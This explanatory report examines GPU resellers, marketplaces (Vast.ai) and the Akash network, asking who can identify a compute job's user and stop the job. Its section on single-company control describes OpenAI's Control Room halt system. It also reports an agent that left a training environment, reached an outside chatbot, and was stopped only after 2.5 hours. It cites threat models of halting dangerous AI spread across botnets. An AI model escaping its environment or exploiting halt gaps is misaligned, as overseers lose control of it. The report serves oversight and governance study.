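# GPU resellers, marketplaces and decentralized compute networks: who can identify the user and stop a job

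## From GPU owner to user: who sees what and who can stop what

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same ability makes them useful for training and running AI models. GPUs are expensive and need a lot of electricity and cooling, and many people want them only for a few hours or months, so a large business has developed to rent them out. Some renters deal directly with the company that owns the machines. Others go through one or more intermediaries, such as a cloud company that leases machines from their owner, or a reseller that rents capacity from the cloud company and rents it out under its own contract.

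The length of this chain matters mainly when outsiders object to what a machine is doing, for instance because it is attacking other computers or because its user is a company legally barred from using such chips. Somebody then has to find out who the user is and stop the job. Here, naming means linking a running job to the legal identity of its end user, the person or organization that decides what runs on the machine and uses the result. Halting means stopping that one job, rather than shutting down the whole machine or cutting off the customer entirely.

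### Machines, jobs and the software that runs them

GPUs sit inside servers (also called nodes or machines), usually several to a server. The servers stand in a data center, a building that supplies them with power, cooling and network connections. If the company that owns the servers doesn't own the building, the landlord can cut the electricity even though it has no contract with anyone who uses the servers.

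A renter of a bare-metal server gets the whole physical machine and installs its own operating system, so the seller keeps little more than remote control of the hardware. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The seller runs a program called the hypervisor, which divides a server's hardware among several virtual machines. A container is a packaged program that shares the server's operating system but runs isolated from other containers. One server can hold several customers' containers, and an administrator can stop one without stopping the others.

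The form of the rental affects what the seller can measure. With a hypervisor or similar privileged software on the machine, a seller can read how hard each GPU is working. Without it, the seller can still measure the machine's power consumption and the traffic between servers, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

The control plane is the software that starts, stops and bills jobs. It records which job runs on which machine for which customer, so whoever operates it has the best chance of stopping one job cleanly. At CoreWeave, a neocloud (a cloud company, smaller than the largest providers, whose main business is renting out GPUs), the company's own engineers design and operate the programs that monitor every node and replace failing ones. But the control plane's operator is often not the machine's owner. Vast.ai is a marketplace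 for machines that other people own, and Akash, a compute network, matches customers with providers through a blockchain.

The renter sees all of this as a bill and a login with a seller. They may pay by card, bank transfer or crypto token.

### A generic chain

The rest of this section uses an invented example. An investment company owns five hundred servers. A neocloud leases them for three years and installs its control plane. A reseller rents twenty of the servers from the neocloud by the month and sells access to them by the hour, as containers, on its own website. A consultancy opens an account with the reseller, and one of the consultancy's clients decides what to run. Each party has contracts with the parties next to it in this chain and normally with nobody else, and its records cover the same parties.

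| Party | Whose identity and payment records it normally holds | What it can normally measure or look up | Can it see the job's contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The neocloud's company papers and bank details | Power use, hardware faults | No |
| Neocloud | The reseller's company papers and bank details | Power, network and often GPU readings; which machines the reseller has | Not normally |
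| Reseller or marketplace | The account holder's name, email, card or token payments, login addresses | Hours billed; which container belongs to which account | Sometimes technically possible, not normal practice |
| Account holder | Whatever it asked of its client | Its own logs | Often |
| End user | Its own | Everything the job reports back | Yes |

*Governing Through the Cloud* has the most detailed inventory of these records. Its survey of privacy policies from large and small compute providers found that they collect names, billing addresses, card data, device identifiers and the IP addresses from which customers log in. Some also collect government identity documents and tax numbers. Customers can fake much of this, but they find it very hard or impossible to falsify the billing records of what hardware they ordered and how long it ran. Power and network readings are harder to fake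 than identity details but easier than billing records, since a customer could disguise a job's pattern, though this would probably slow the job. A seller's records are therefore more reliable evidence of what hardware was used than of who used it.

Providers do not normally retain or inspect customers' code and data, and their terms of service typically forbid it unless the customer agrees, the law compels it or the health of the cluster requires it. A provider can still infer something about a job without inspecting either. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites classifiers, trained on readings from more than 3,000 GPU jobs, that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly run those jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data center, and a 5% error rate would produce many false alarms across thousands of customers.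 Even a perfect classifier would identify only the kind of job, such as a large training run, and not whose it was.

### Four kinds of identity

"Who is the customer?" has at least four answers, and sellers, police and export officials often want different ones.

An account is the seller's record of a customer, with a username, an email address and a means of payment. The account belongs to a legal person, either a human being or a registered company, that signed the contract and that a court can summon. If the legal person is a company, another company may own it, and so on up to the ultimate parent at the top of the ownership chain. The end user, or actual operator, decides what runs. All four can lead to the same person, as when a student rents one GPU with her own card, or to different parties. In a hypothetical case, the account "render-team-7" belongs to an Irish company owned by a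 holding company in Dubai, while a laboratory in Brazil that neither company owns sends the jobs.

Each check establishes something different about a customer. A successful card payment shows that the card works. An identity document or an extract from a company register establishes the legal person, if the document is genuine. Finding a company's ultimate parent requires searching ownership records, sometimes in countries that do not publish them. For customers that rent at the scale of frontier AI training, *Governing Through the Cloud* points to how banks treat risky clients under their know-your-customer (KYC) duties to check and record who a customer is. Banks may commission intelligence reports on the client and on its beneficial owner, the party that ultimately owns or controls it. A seller can afford such reports for the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips, but hardly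 for a hundred thousand customers who each spend forty dollars.

None of these documents identifies the operator, because an account holder can pass every check with a real passport and a real company and then give the login to somebody else. To identify that person, an investigator has to ask the account holder or find evidence in the job itself.

### Ways to halt a job, and what else stops with it

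The narrowest way to halt a job is to stop its container, which leaves the customer's other jobs running. The party that runs the control plane, or an administrator on the server, can do this. Much of the software that manages containers automatically restarts failed ones, so the operator also has to cancel the job. Stopping the container erases whatever the program held only in memory, including evidence that might have helped identify the user, so a careful operator freezes or copies the container first.

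An owner can stop a job without knowing anything about containers by switching off the machine, but this also stops every other job on that server. It may not stop the offending job for good. CoreWeave advertises that its control plane takes faulty nodes out of rotation, sends the work elsewhere and triggers automated recovery to keep customers' jobs on track, which is useful to a customer who trains a model for weeks. But if an owner switches off a machine without telling the company that runs such a control plane, the software may treat the shutdown as a hardware fault and resume the offending job on another machine.

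Cutting a machine's network connection isolates the program but leaves it running. This works very well when the machine is attacking others, because it stops the attack at once and preserves the contents of memory for investigators. It does much less against a training run, which exchanges little data with the outside while it runs. If several customers share one outgoing address, blocking that address affects all of them.

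Suspending the account is the method providers know best, and *Governing Through the Cloud* rates it as highly feasible and widely used. It stops everything the customer runs, so the damage depends on who the customer is. In 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, and a major outage followed (Hale, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, 2026). Railway blamed Google for "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status". In the invented chain above, the neocloud would do the same kind of harm if it suspended the reseller, because the customers on all twenty servers would lose their work over one customer.

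Cutting the power is the crudest way to stop a job. An unplanned outage at a Google data center zone in London on the morning of October 20, 2026 gives an idea of how much it can disrupt. Google Cloud's incident notice, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), listed nearly forty affected products. Almost six hours after the power event began, Google was still restoring existing jobs, and customers could not reliably start new ones. The bank Revolut, which has 1.3 million customers in Switzerland alone, was among the affected services, according to Netzwoche's *Störung bei Google Cloud beeinträchtigt zahlreiche Dienste in der Schweiz und Europa* (2026).

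Instead of renting a machine, some users send requests to a company that runs an AI model for them. That company sits between the GPU owner and the user, and it can also restrict or stop use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, lists slowing a customer's requests, suspending one customer or workspace, withdrawing a version of the model, and closing the platform. Under Anthropic's usage policy, for example, restrictions escalate from throttling to suspension to termination.

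A provider that rents out raw machines has less selective controls. In 2024, when *Governing Through the Cloud* was published, such a provider could not cut off a particular model, even one behaving like a computer worm, without looking at the customer's code or data. Otherwise, someone had to give it a job number, a container name, or an IP address together with a time.

### Why naming takes longer than halting

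Suppose an investigator has such an address and time, and they lead to the neocloud in the invented chain. The neocloud can say that it rents the machine to the reseller. The reseller can say which account had the container at that moment, and who registered it. The consultancy that holds the account can say which client it was working for. The investigator cannot put the three questions at once, because each answer contains the address for the next question. So the delays add up, and the chances of getting an answer multiply. If link *i* takes time *tᵢ* and answers with probability *pᵢ*, and the links behave independently, then over *n* links

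total time = *t₁* + *t₂* + … + *tₙ*

chance of a name = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*

As an illustration, if each of three links takes 24 hours and has an 80% chance of answering, a successful trace takes 72 hours and the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Two more links of the same quality raise the time to 120 hours and lower the chance to about 33%. To reach 90% over three links, each would have to answer about 96.5% of the time. Real links are not equally reliable, and if the reseller never recorded who its customers were, the trace has no chance of success, however reliable the other links are.

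Only one party in the chain has to be able to match a job to a machine and stop the job. On the same illustrative figures, a request to one such party has an 80% chance of succeeding within 24 hours. If two parties could each do it, such as the neocloud and the reseller, the investigator can ask both on the same day, and the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%. Extra links in the chain always make the user harder to identify, but they can make the job easier to stop if the added party has real control over the machines. A broker who only passes on contracts has no such control and doesn't improve the odds.

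However, stopping a job quickly can also stop the jobs of innocent customers. The neocloud knows that the offending machine is one of the reseller's twenty and can switch it off, but only the reseller knows which container on it belongs to the suspect account. If the reseller does not reply, the neocloud must either wait or shut down the whole machine, without knowing who the user is or whether the complaint is justified.

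*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that switching off a dangerous AI model on known infrastructure is practical if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats shutdown as fairly straightforward if the AI system stays inside data centers and somebody has found the hardware. It is more pessimistic about many copies spread over consumer machines or a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A long rental chain lies somewhere between these cases. The hardware may well be in an ordinary data center, but the knowledge of which machine to stop is scattered among companies.

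Stopping a job by closing the account also has only a brief effect if the reseller doesn't learn who the user is. The user can open another account with a new email address and card, perhaps at a different seller, and start the same job again. Nothing links the two accounts unless the sellers compare records. A user can also prepare for a closure by splitting the work across several accounts or providers. Trying to identify the user without stopping the job lets it keep running, for three days in the example, while inquiries pass down the chain. It is usually sensible to isolate or stop the job first, keep the records, and then trace the user, but this requires someone in the chain who is willing to act against an unknown customer.

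### When one company holds the whole chain

The easiest case is a company that stops its own jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of November 18, 2026, says a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system, which connects every research job that uses a model, including the training and testing of AI agents.

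According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system or a person stops a job by sending its ID to Control Room. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if Control Room has marked it as stopped. This can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software uses a cache, a temporary store of earlier permission checks. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back, which stops everybody's research along with the suspect job.

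Identifying the user takes no time here, because the company is its own customer and the job ID leads to a project. The figure also covers only the last step. On September 20, 2026, before OpenAI announced the system, one of its agents got out of a training environment and reached an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, as Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

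A company that rents out GPUs cannot simply copy Control Room, which works because OpenAI also runs the software that produces the model's output and can control access to it. A rental customer runs that software itself, in its own container or on its own bare-metal server, so the rental company has only the halts described above. Even the developers of the largest models may not fit the single-company case. Stan, citing Bloomberg, notes that such models run across data centers around the world, and that the company may not control all of them.

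## Vast.ai: a peer-to-peer GPU marketplace

Vast.ai is a peer-to-peer marketplace where independent owners, called hosts, rent GPU machines to customers, called renters. Vast.ai Inc., the Los Angeles company that runs it, matches the two sides and takes the payments. Hosts range from professional data centers to people with one gaming PC at home. The company reports hundreds of hosts and more than 120,000 customers on its host recruitment page, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*.

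This chain is shorter than the invented one above because only the marketplace sits between host and renter. Vast.ai deals with both and runs the control plane, so it can match a container to an account. Whether it can match the account to a person depends on what information it asked the renter for.

### One rental, step by step

A new host opens an account that cannot also be used for renting, completes identity verification and accepts Vast.ai's hosting agreement. The host then sets up the machine without the company's help, installing Ubuntu (a Linux operating system) and Nvidia's drivers, opening network ports on the router so that renters can connect directly, and installing Vast.ai's daemon, a background program that carries out instructions from the company's servers. Finally, the host publishes an offer with a price, an end date and a minimum number of GPUs. If the minimum is one,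 an eight-GPU machine can serve eight renters at once.

A renter opens an account, confirms an email address and deposits at least $5. They choose a template, which specifies the container's software and settings, search the offers by GPU type and price, and click to rent. The host's machine then downloads the container and starts it. This is quick if the machine already has a copy of the software, but otherwise it can take 10 to 60 minutes.

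Almost all rentals are Docker containers, and a few are virtual machines. The renter's program runs on the host's computer and uses the host's internet connection, so if the program attacks somebody, the victim sees the host's IP address.

### Checks on hosts and checks on renters

Vast.ai asks every host to verify its identity and checks the data center partners in its "secure cloud" tier more closely. According to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, the company audits these partners and compiles documents on each one's ownership structure, source of funds and identity. It also requires them to sign a longer contract and hold at least a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These checks are similar to those a bank makes when a company opens an account, and they help identify a partner's ultimate parent as well as the legal entity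 itself.

The "verified" label on ordinary hosts comes from a test of the machine, which does not check who owns it. The same document describes verification as a manual test of reliability. Elsewhere Vast.ai describes a fully automatic process that depends on the machine's reliability, infrastructure, speed score, and current supply and demand.

Payout records can also identify hosts, and a US host can hardly get paid without giving someone a legal name. Hosts paid through the payment service Stripe Connect keep a name, address and US tax or social security number on file there, and Vast.ai itself collects a tax form from US hosts who use the transfer service Wise, according to its *guide to taxes*.

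Vast.ai's sign-up steps require renters to provide a working email address and make a payment, but not to show an identity document. Vast.ai's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists names, postal addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth among the information the company may collect. Users don't have to provide this information, though some features may be unavailable if they don't. The company also records IP addresses, and users can look up the history of addresses that accessed their own account.

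Renters who pay by card leave a name, though Vast.ai may not have it. In *Billing*, the company says that card numbers go directly to its payment processor, Stripe, and that it never sees or stores them. An investigator may therefore have to ask Stripe or the bank for the cardholder's name.

Renters can also pay in crypto through the payment companies BitPay and Crypto.com. Vast.ai may then hold no more than an email address, some login IP addresses and a record that a payment arrived. The invoice doesn't need a name either, because the account's email address goes on the "Bill To" line if the renter leaves the billing details blank. A renter who uses a throwaway email address and a service that hides their location would leave Vast.ai with very little identifying information, though the payment company, or the exchange where the renter bought the coins, may know more.

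Vast.ai also lets users transfer credit to each other. The sender needs only the recipient's email address and cannot reverse the transfer. Someone could therefore buy credit with a real card and transfer it to a person who has given the company nothing but an email address. The billing history includes transfers, so Vast.ai could trace the credit to its buyer, but the buyer may have sold it online to someone they cannot identify.

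Clore.ai, a rival marketplace, keeps even less identifying information. According to its *FAQ*, a new customer signs up with an email address and a password, and the payment methods are Bitcoin, two dollar-linked coins and Clore.ai's own token. Because customers don't pay by card, they can't be identified through card records.

Commercial interest explains much of the difference between how hosts and renters are checked. Renters upload code and data to a stranger's machine, so checks on hosts help to sell rentals. Renters pay in advance, so the marketplace takes little risk by not knowing who they are. People harmed by a renter have the best reason to want the renter's name, but they are not customers, so the marketplace has little reason of its own to collect it unless the law requires this, as a proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers might.

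Vast.ai has some defense against a renter who loses one account and opens another. Under its privacy policy, it may compare users' personal information to find people who operate under several names, and it keeps a history of changed details to investigate fraud. This should work against people who reuse a name or phone number, but it is much weaker against someone who never gave either.

### What host and renter learn about each other

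Vast.ai's control panel shows a renter a number for the host or data center, a number for the physical machine, and a description of the hardware, according to Vast.ai's *manage instances*. It does not show the host's name. *Vast.ai*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, describes a test of the marketplace by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates GPU clouds in a series called ClusterMAX. The firm's first rental ran in Czechia on an unknown provider's equipment. The firm looked up the machine's IP address and found signs of two Czech companies, E-Infra and Zoner Cloud, but could not tell which, if either, was the provider.

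Even with experience and a working login on the machine, the testers ended up using the same method as an outsider who had never heard of Vast.ai. The company audits its data center partners, so it could have told them who the provider was, but it shows renters only the provider's country. The testers gave Vast.ai a bronze rating, the lowest category they directly recommend, and judged it suitable mainly for individual developers and hobbyists, partly because its containers do not support the usual tools for running one job across many machines. The typical job on this chain is therefore small, and an attack or a scam is a more likely concern than the training of a very large model.

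Hosts learn even less about renters. The commands Vast.ai gives them show their machines, earnings and reports of technical problems, and none of the commands' descriptions mentions a renter's name. Hosts have no established way to message renters, even to tell them that a fault is fixed.

Technically, though, a host could find out a lot, because they administer the machine that runs the container. A personal guide to the marketplace, *Section C · Economics & operations*, warns that a malicious host could log a container's network traffic or open its files. These might well contain the renter's name, or a password for another service where the name is on record. Vast.ai requires hosts to isolate and protect renters' data, and argues that they have "limited incentive" to look, because a host needs time to build up a reputation and would have trouble finding anything valuable. That argument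 is about data theft, and has little bearing on a host who receives a complaint about an attack and wants to know who is responsible. But the duty to protect the data still applies, so a cautious host will probably leave the files alone.

### Who can stop the container

Vast.ai's API, the commands that customers' programs use to control the service, has several ways to interrupt a running container. They differ a good deal in what remains afterward.

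| Command | Effect on the host's machine | Does the job come back? | What survives on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts the container and frees the GPU | Only if someone starts it again and a GPU is available | The renter's data |
| Reboot | Stops the container and starts it again | Yes, at once | The renter's data |
| Recycle | Removes the container and builds a new one from the original software | A fresh copy starts | The original software |
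| Destroy | Deletes the container for good | No | Nothing |

*Vast.ai Documentation*, the company's technical reference, lists these as tools for renters, who can use them only on their own containers. But the daemon lets Vast.ai act on the host's machine, and the documentation describes reboot and recycle as Docker commands that run there. The company also stops containers every day without the renter's consent, because the system automatically halts an account's containers when its balance, updated every few seconds, falls to zero. So Vast.ai can halt one renter's containers while others on the same machine keep running. It can do so because a single company runs the control plane, which is not true of networks with no central operator, such as Akash.

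A program can destroy a container by sending one web request with an access key and the container's number. *destroy instance* shows the reply, a line confirming success. Vast.ai does not publish how long the deletion takes on the host's machine, and its servers cannot send the instruction to a machine that is offline.

For an investigation, the stop command is usually better than destroy, which also deletes the evidence. The renter can also destroy the container and its data at any time. If a renter has no card on file and runs out of credit, the system deletes their containers and stored data after a grace period that depends on how much they usually spend. Renters who pay in crypto are the hardest to identify, and unless they have saved a backup card, their data is also the most likely to be deleted before investigators finish drafting a legal request.

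Vast.ai also sells a service called Serverless, in which the customer never picks a machine. The customer sets up an endpoint, a fixed address that receives requests, and Vast.ai's software rents and releases containers behind it as demand changes. Stopping one container may not stop the job, because the software can start another on a different host's machine. Someone has to delete the endpoint to stop it. The user is also harder to identify, because the account holder may be a company whose own customers send the requests.

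### What a host can do

Hosts have few official ways to remove a particular renter. Through the API, they can offer or withdraw a machine, set a minimum bid, schedule maintenance, remove expired contracts and manage their own background jobs, but none of these commands ends a running rental.

The contract doesn't help the host stop a job either. Vast.ai fixes the price and end date of a rental when the renter accepts the offer, and it tells hosts they can't change them afterward. In one of its examples, a machine has four A100s, a type of Nvidia data center GPU. Client A rents two of them from January 5 to March 31. The host then raises the price and sets a later end date, and Client B rents the other two from February 1 to June 30. Suppose A's container begins attacking other computers on February 10. The host can withdraw the offer to keep new renters away, but A's rental still has 49 days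 to run. If the host switches the machine off, B's job stops as well. Vast.ai's public guidance to hosts has no exception for renters who misbehave.

The host can still unplug the machine, or log in as administrator and stop the container, but this lowers the machine's reliability score. A new machine starts at 60%, and its score rises as it stays available. A machine that goes offline loses points, and it loses more if it earns well. It also loses its "verified" label while it has an active error. A host can reduce the penalty by scheduling maintenance first, but Vast.ai then notifies the renters and advises them to save their work, which would also warn an attacker.

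A host may be able to pause one interruptible job without affecting the machine's other renters. Renters bid for interruptible rentals at a discount, and the job pauses if somebody rents the same GPUs at full price. Vast.ai offers hosts free rentals of their own machines only for testing, but a host could in principle use one to pause an interruptible job.

TensorDock is another marketplace for independent owners' machines. Under its *Supplier Hosting Agreement*, an owner whose hardware loses a customer's data may have to pay up to the previous month's earnings from that server. An owner who shuts down a whole machine to stop one attacker could therefore lose up to a month's earnings from that machine if the shutdown destroys another customer's files.

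### Where to complain, and how long it takes

Vast.ai does not appear to publish an address for complaints about renters' behavior or a deadline for acting on them. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers reports of security flaws in the website, billing system, host software and container isolation, but not what users run. The company promises "quick and effective responses" to security incidents without giving a number of hours. Complainants are left with general contacts, including an email address for the privacy officer in the privacy policy and a Los Angeles postal address and phone number in the *Data Processing Agreement*. In *Vast.ai*, an old thread on the fast.ai programming forum, the company wrote that it preferred online chat or email to the phone.

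TensorDock's published rules are more explicit. They forbid malware, break-ins and forged network traffic, and TensorDock reserves the right to suspend an account or slow its internet connection if the customer uses far more bandwidth than others do. Slowing the connection is gentler than any of Vast.ai's four commands, and it suits cases where nobody is yet sure that the traffic is malicious.

Vast.ai is probably under much less pressure to act quickly on abuse complaints than some conventional hosting companies. Its renters normally use IP addresses from the hosts' own internet providers, so complaints tend to reach the providers and hosts rather than Vast.ai. Advin Servers, by contrast, borrows its IP addresses from other companies, and its agreement with them requires it to act within a certain time. Under its August 2026 rules, Advin gives a customer 24 hours to answer an abuse complaint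 before suspending the server, or suspends the whole account immediately if the account looks suspicious.

### An investigator with only an IP address

In a hypothetical case, a company in Lyon sees repeated break-in attempts from one IP address. The address belongs to a home connection in Brno, where a student rents out two gaming PCs on Vast.ai. The company's investigator knows the address and the time of the attempts, but not that a marketplace is involved.

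Public registers show which organization holds an IP address. *My Linode has been targeted*, a question-and-answer page from the hosting company Linode, recommends looking this up with the "whois" command. The first complaint therefore goes to the student's internet provider, through its abuse contact if it has one. It should include log entries, the time and time zone, and the port numbers, because the student's household and several renters may share the address.

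The provider knows its subscriber but will rarely name them to a private company in another country. It may pass on the complaint, do nothing, or cut the connection, which also takes the student and every other renter offline. On a mailing list for European network operators, Schechter (2025) complained that one cloud provider had not answered any abuse reports in months. That is one person's account, but an investigator should have someone else to contact if the provider does not respond.

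The second call is to the student, if the provider forwards the complaint or the police obtain the student's name. The student can recognize the machine as a Vast.ai rental, supply its machine number and rental times, and end the attack by unplugging the network cable.

The investigator next contacts Vast.ai, which can use the machine number and the time to find the container, stop it, and look up the account. An investigator who already suspects a rental marketplace can write to Vast.ai and the internet provider on the same day, because Vast.ai needs its machines' network addresses to connect renters to them and can presumably search by IP address.

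The last companies to call depend on what the account contains. A card payment leads to Stripe and then a bank, a crypto payment leads to BitPay or Crypto.com, and login IP addresses lead to another internet provider, perhaps in a third country. Each company may ask for a court order.

Police can get a renter's identity from Vast.ai more easily than the company in Lyon can. Under its privacy policy, Vast.ai may disclose personal information in response to a subpoena, a court order, or just a request for cooperation from a law enforcement agency. It may also disclose information at its own discretion, to investigate illegal activity or to protect other people, but a private complainant cannot compel it to. They would do better to ask Vast.ai to stop the container and keep the records, since it can do both without revealing anything about the renter.

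If the address is in a data center, the register probably names the data center or a hosting company, which can say whose rack the machine is in. For a secure cloud partner, Vast.ai already has documents that identify the business. This makes the owner quicker to find, but the renter is just as hard to find, having signed up with an email address and $5 in either case.

With the generic chain's illustrative figures of 24 hours and an 80% chance of an answer per link, going through the internet provider, the student, Vast.ai and the payment company would take roughly 96 hours and succeed about 41% of the time. An investigator who knew from the start that the address belonged to a Vast.ai machine would need only the last two links, which would take 48 hours and succeed 64% of the time. A public note in the address records, or a page where anyone could check whether an IP address belongs to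 a Vast.ai host, would save those two days without revealing the renter's name.

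## Akash: a compute network run through a blockchain

Akash is a marketplace for computing power where a blockchain, rather than a company like Vast.ai, does the matching and bookkeeping. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that none can change an entry alone. On Akash, about 100 computers called validators check new entries and add them. Machine owners ("providers") and renters ("tenants") deal with each other by writing signed messages into this ledger.

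The network opened in 2020 and began offering GPUs in 2023. It is small, with 61 active providers and 249 GPUs, about half of them in use, on June 23, 2026, according to *Akash Network AKT*, a personal blog post. Overclock Labs, which created Akash, still contributes more to the software than anyone else, but it is not a party to the leases, so an investigator who contacts it about an ordinary job reaches only the software's developer.

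### From order to running job

A tenant needs a crypto wallet, which is essentially a pair of cryptographic keys. One key produces a public address that works like an account number, and the other signs messages. A program can generate a wallet in a moment without anyone issuing it, so an AI agent can have one as easily as a person can.

The tenant then writes a file listing the container's software and the hardware it needs, and pays a deposit into escrow, an account controlled by the ledger's software, which pays out by fixed rules. Moore, in the March 2026 conference talk *Akash Network*, summarizes the rest as three signed messages: the tenant posts the hardware requirements as an order, providers answer with bids, and the tenant accepts one, which creates a lease.

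Providers' software bids automatically. In a 2022 log in Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*, a provider's software completed its bid a third of a second after detecting an order. Most bids arrive within 30 to 120 seconds, according to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, and the ledger confirms the lease about six seconds after the tenant accepts, which is roughly how long validators take to add a block of new entries to the ledger.

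The provider learns what it is going to run only after the lease exists. The tenant then sends the full job description, or manifest, straight to the provider over an encrypted web connection, and the ledger never holds it. The manifest names the container's software and contains its settings and any passwords for downloading private software. Before the lease, the provider sees little more than the size of machine the tenant wants, so it cannot turn a job down because of its content until it has already committed its hardware.

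Akash deducts rent from escrow with every block, and the containers stop if the escrow runs out. In one example from the documentation, a bid of 10,000 millionths of a credit per block comes to 6 credits an hour, or about $4,320 for a 30-day month at a dollar per credit.

### What anyone can look up

Anyone can read the ledger, which lists the tenant's wallet address, the provider's address, the hardware, the price, and when the lease began and ended. It does not contain a legal name, the IP address the tenant connected from, or the name of the program. Moore calls the record permanent, but that depends on people continuing to keep copies, which matters now that Akash plans to leave its own blockchain.

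An investigator with only an IP address has an easier start on Akash than on Vast.ai, because Akash providers publish the web address of their control software. The investigator could look up the IP addresses behind all 61 providers' web addresses in minutes and compare them with the attacker's, although this fails if a provider's outgoing traffic uses a different address. The ledger then lists every wallet that held a lease with that provider at the time of the attack. If there were several, the provider has to identify the one responsible. Its software labels each job with the tenant's wallet address, so it can match a container to a wallet with one command.

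The provider may be hard to reach. Its public entry has fields for an email address and a website, but both are blank in the example in Akash's guide. Anyone with administrator access to a suitable server can install the provider software, so a provider may be renting its machines from someone who isn't listed on the ledger.

Once the investigator has the wallet address, they have to trace the money that went into it. Moore instructs new users to buy a widely traded coin, move it to an exchange that runs on a blockchain, swap it there for AKT, Akash's token, and withdraw the AKT to a wallet. Most of these steps leave public records. If the first coin came from an exchange that checks its customers' identity, that exchange has the user's name. In that case the investigator has to ask two parties, the provider and the exchange, which is as many as when they already know that a machine belongs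 to Vast.ai. If the coins came from a friend or a seller who didn't check identity, the trail probably ends at the wallet.

The person who pays may also not be the user. Akash Network promotes a feature that lets several parties pay into one deployment's escrow, so that a grant program, for example, can sponsor a developer's GPUs without controlling what runs on them. Someone identified through a deposit may therefore not know what the job does.

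### The route that collects a name

Most people who use Akash through its main website, the Console, never handle a crypto wallet. Horn's *Introducing*, the post that announced card payments, explains that customers previously had to hold a wallet and pay in AKT or a dollar-linked coin. Akash Network's *Console Split* reports that by April 2026 more than 85% of spending on the Console came from card users. That figure excludes tenants who use the command line or other software.

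Since May 18, 2026, Akash's Console has served only customers who sign in with an email address or a Google or GitHub account. Everyone else uses Console Air, a program that tenants can run on their own computers and that requires only a wallet. Beauchamp pointed out in *Introducing Console Air* that both lead to the same providers and the same ledger.

The Console's operator creates a wallet for each customer and signs messages with it, an arrangement that Akash Network's *Console Air onboarding* describes as custodial. This puts a company-like intermediary back between tenant and provider. Because the operator signs for the tenant, it can send the message that closes the tenant's deployment, which no provider can do. It already closes some jobs automatically. Akash Network's *Console* (2025) says that trial customers must enter a valid card and that trial deployments end after 24 hours.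 For these customers, the Console can do roughly what Vast.ai can, and the card links them to a payment company and a bank.

It is less clear who should receive a police request. The website's *Privacy Policy* names the Decentralized Cloud Foundation in the Cayman Islands as operator. It allows disclosure to meet an enforceable government request or to protect the public from harm. However, the policy dates from January 2023, before the Console took cards, and does not specifically cover card customers.

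### What a provider can stop, and for how long

Akash's blockchain records only the marketplace, while the containers run on each provider's own systems, as Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* explains in its technical overview. A provider that receives a complaint can therefore stop a job without asking anybody. Unlike a Vast.ai host, it can send a message that closes its own bid, after which its software terminates the container and the lease ends, without affecting its other tenants.

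A provider that closes a job cannot close the tenant's deployment, which is the standing request for hardware together with the remaining escrow. The deployment changes from "open" to "paused", and the escrow stays in place. The tenant can then reopen bidding with one message and accept a different provider's bid. Akash's published timings are about 6 seconds for the message, 30 to 120 seconds for bids and another 6 seconds for the new lease. The switch therefore takes between about 42 seconds and a little over two minutes, plus the time to download the software. A script could do it unattended. The provider that closed the job might bid on it again, because its software bids automatically.

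| Event | Who causes it | Delay the ledger imposes | What happens to the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the deployment | Tenant | None | It ends, and unspent escrow returns to the tenant |
| Closing the lease | Tenant | None | A new order opens automatically |
| Closing the bid, no notice agreed | Provider | None | It pauses until the tenant reopens bidding |
| Closing the bid, notice agreed | Provider | 1 hour to 30 days | It pauses until the tenant reopens bidding |
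| Escrow runs out | Nobody needs to act | None | The containers stop, and the tenant needs a new deployment |

How much a tenant loses from an interruption depends on the job. By default, a container's files disappear when it restarts, and even the more durable storage stays with the old provider. A tenant who was training a model and saved nothing elsewhere therefore loses all progress, while someone running a break-in script loses a minute or two. Akash recommends that tenants who need high availability run copies with several providers at once, in which case one provider can stop only the copy it hosts.

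The notice period in the table is new. Akash Network's *Resource Reclamation*, a specification finished in June 2026, addresses the complaint that providers could end a lease without warning and tenants lost work. A tenant can now require a minimum notice period, such as 24 hours, and only providers that offer at least that much may bid. To end such a lease, the provider must first announce that it wants the hardware back and give a reason. The ledger then rejects any attempt to close the bid until the period is over, and rent continues at the full rate.

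The specification has no exception for abuse. If an attacker asked for 30 days' notice and the provider agreed, the ledger would keep the lease open for a month after the provider announced that it wanted out, and the attacker would learn from the announcement how long was left. But the rule controls only the ledger. The provider administers its own machines and could still delete the container or disconnect it from the network. The lease would stay open and the escrow would keep paying for a job that no longer ran, so an honest provider would have to settle with the tenant somehow. Most providers would presumably break their promise of notice rather than host an attack for a month.

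### Validators, token holders and the founding company

Permanently stopping a job would require someone who can act against the tenant's wallet. Overclock Labs can't do this alone, because it doesn't hold the keys of tenants who keep their own.

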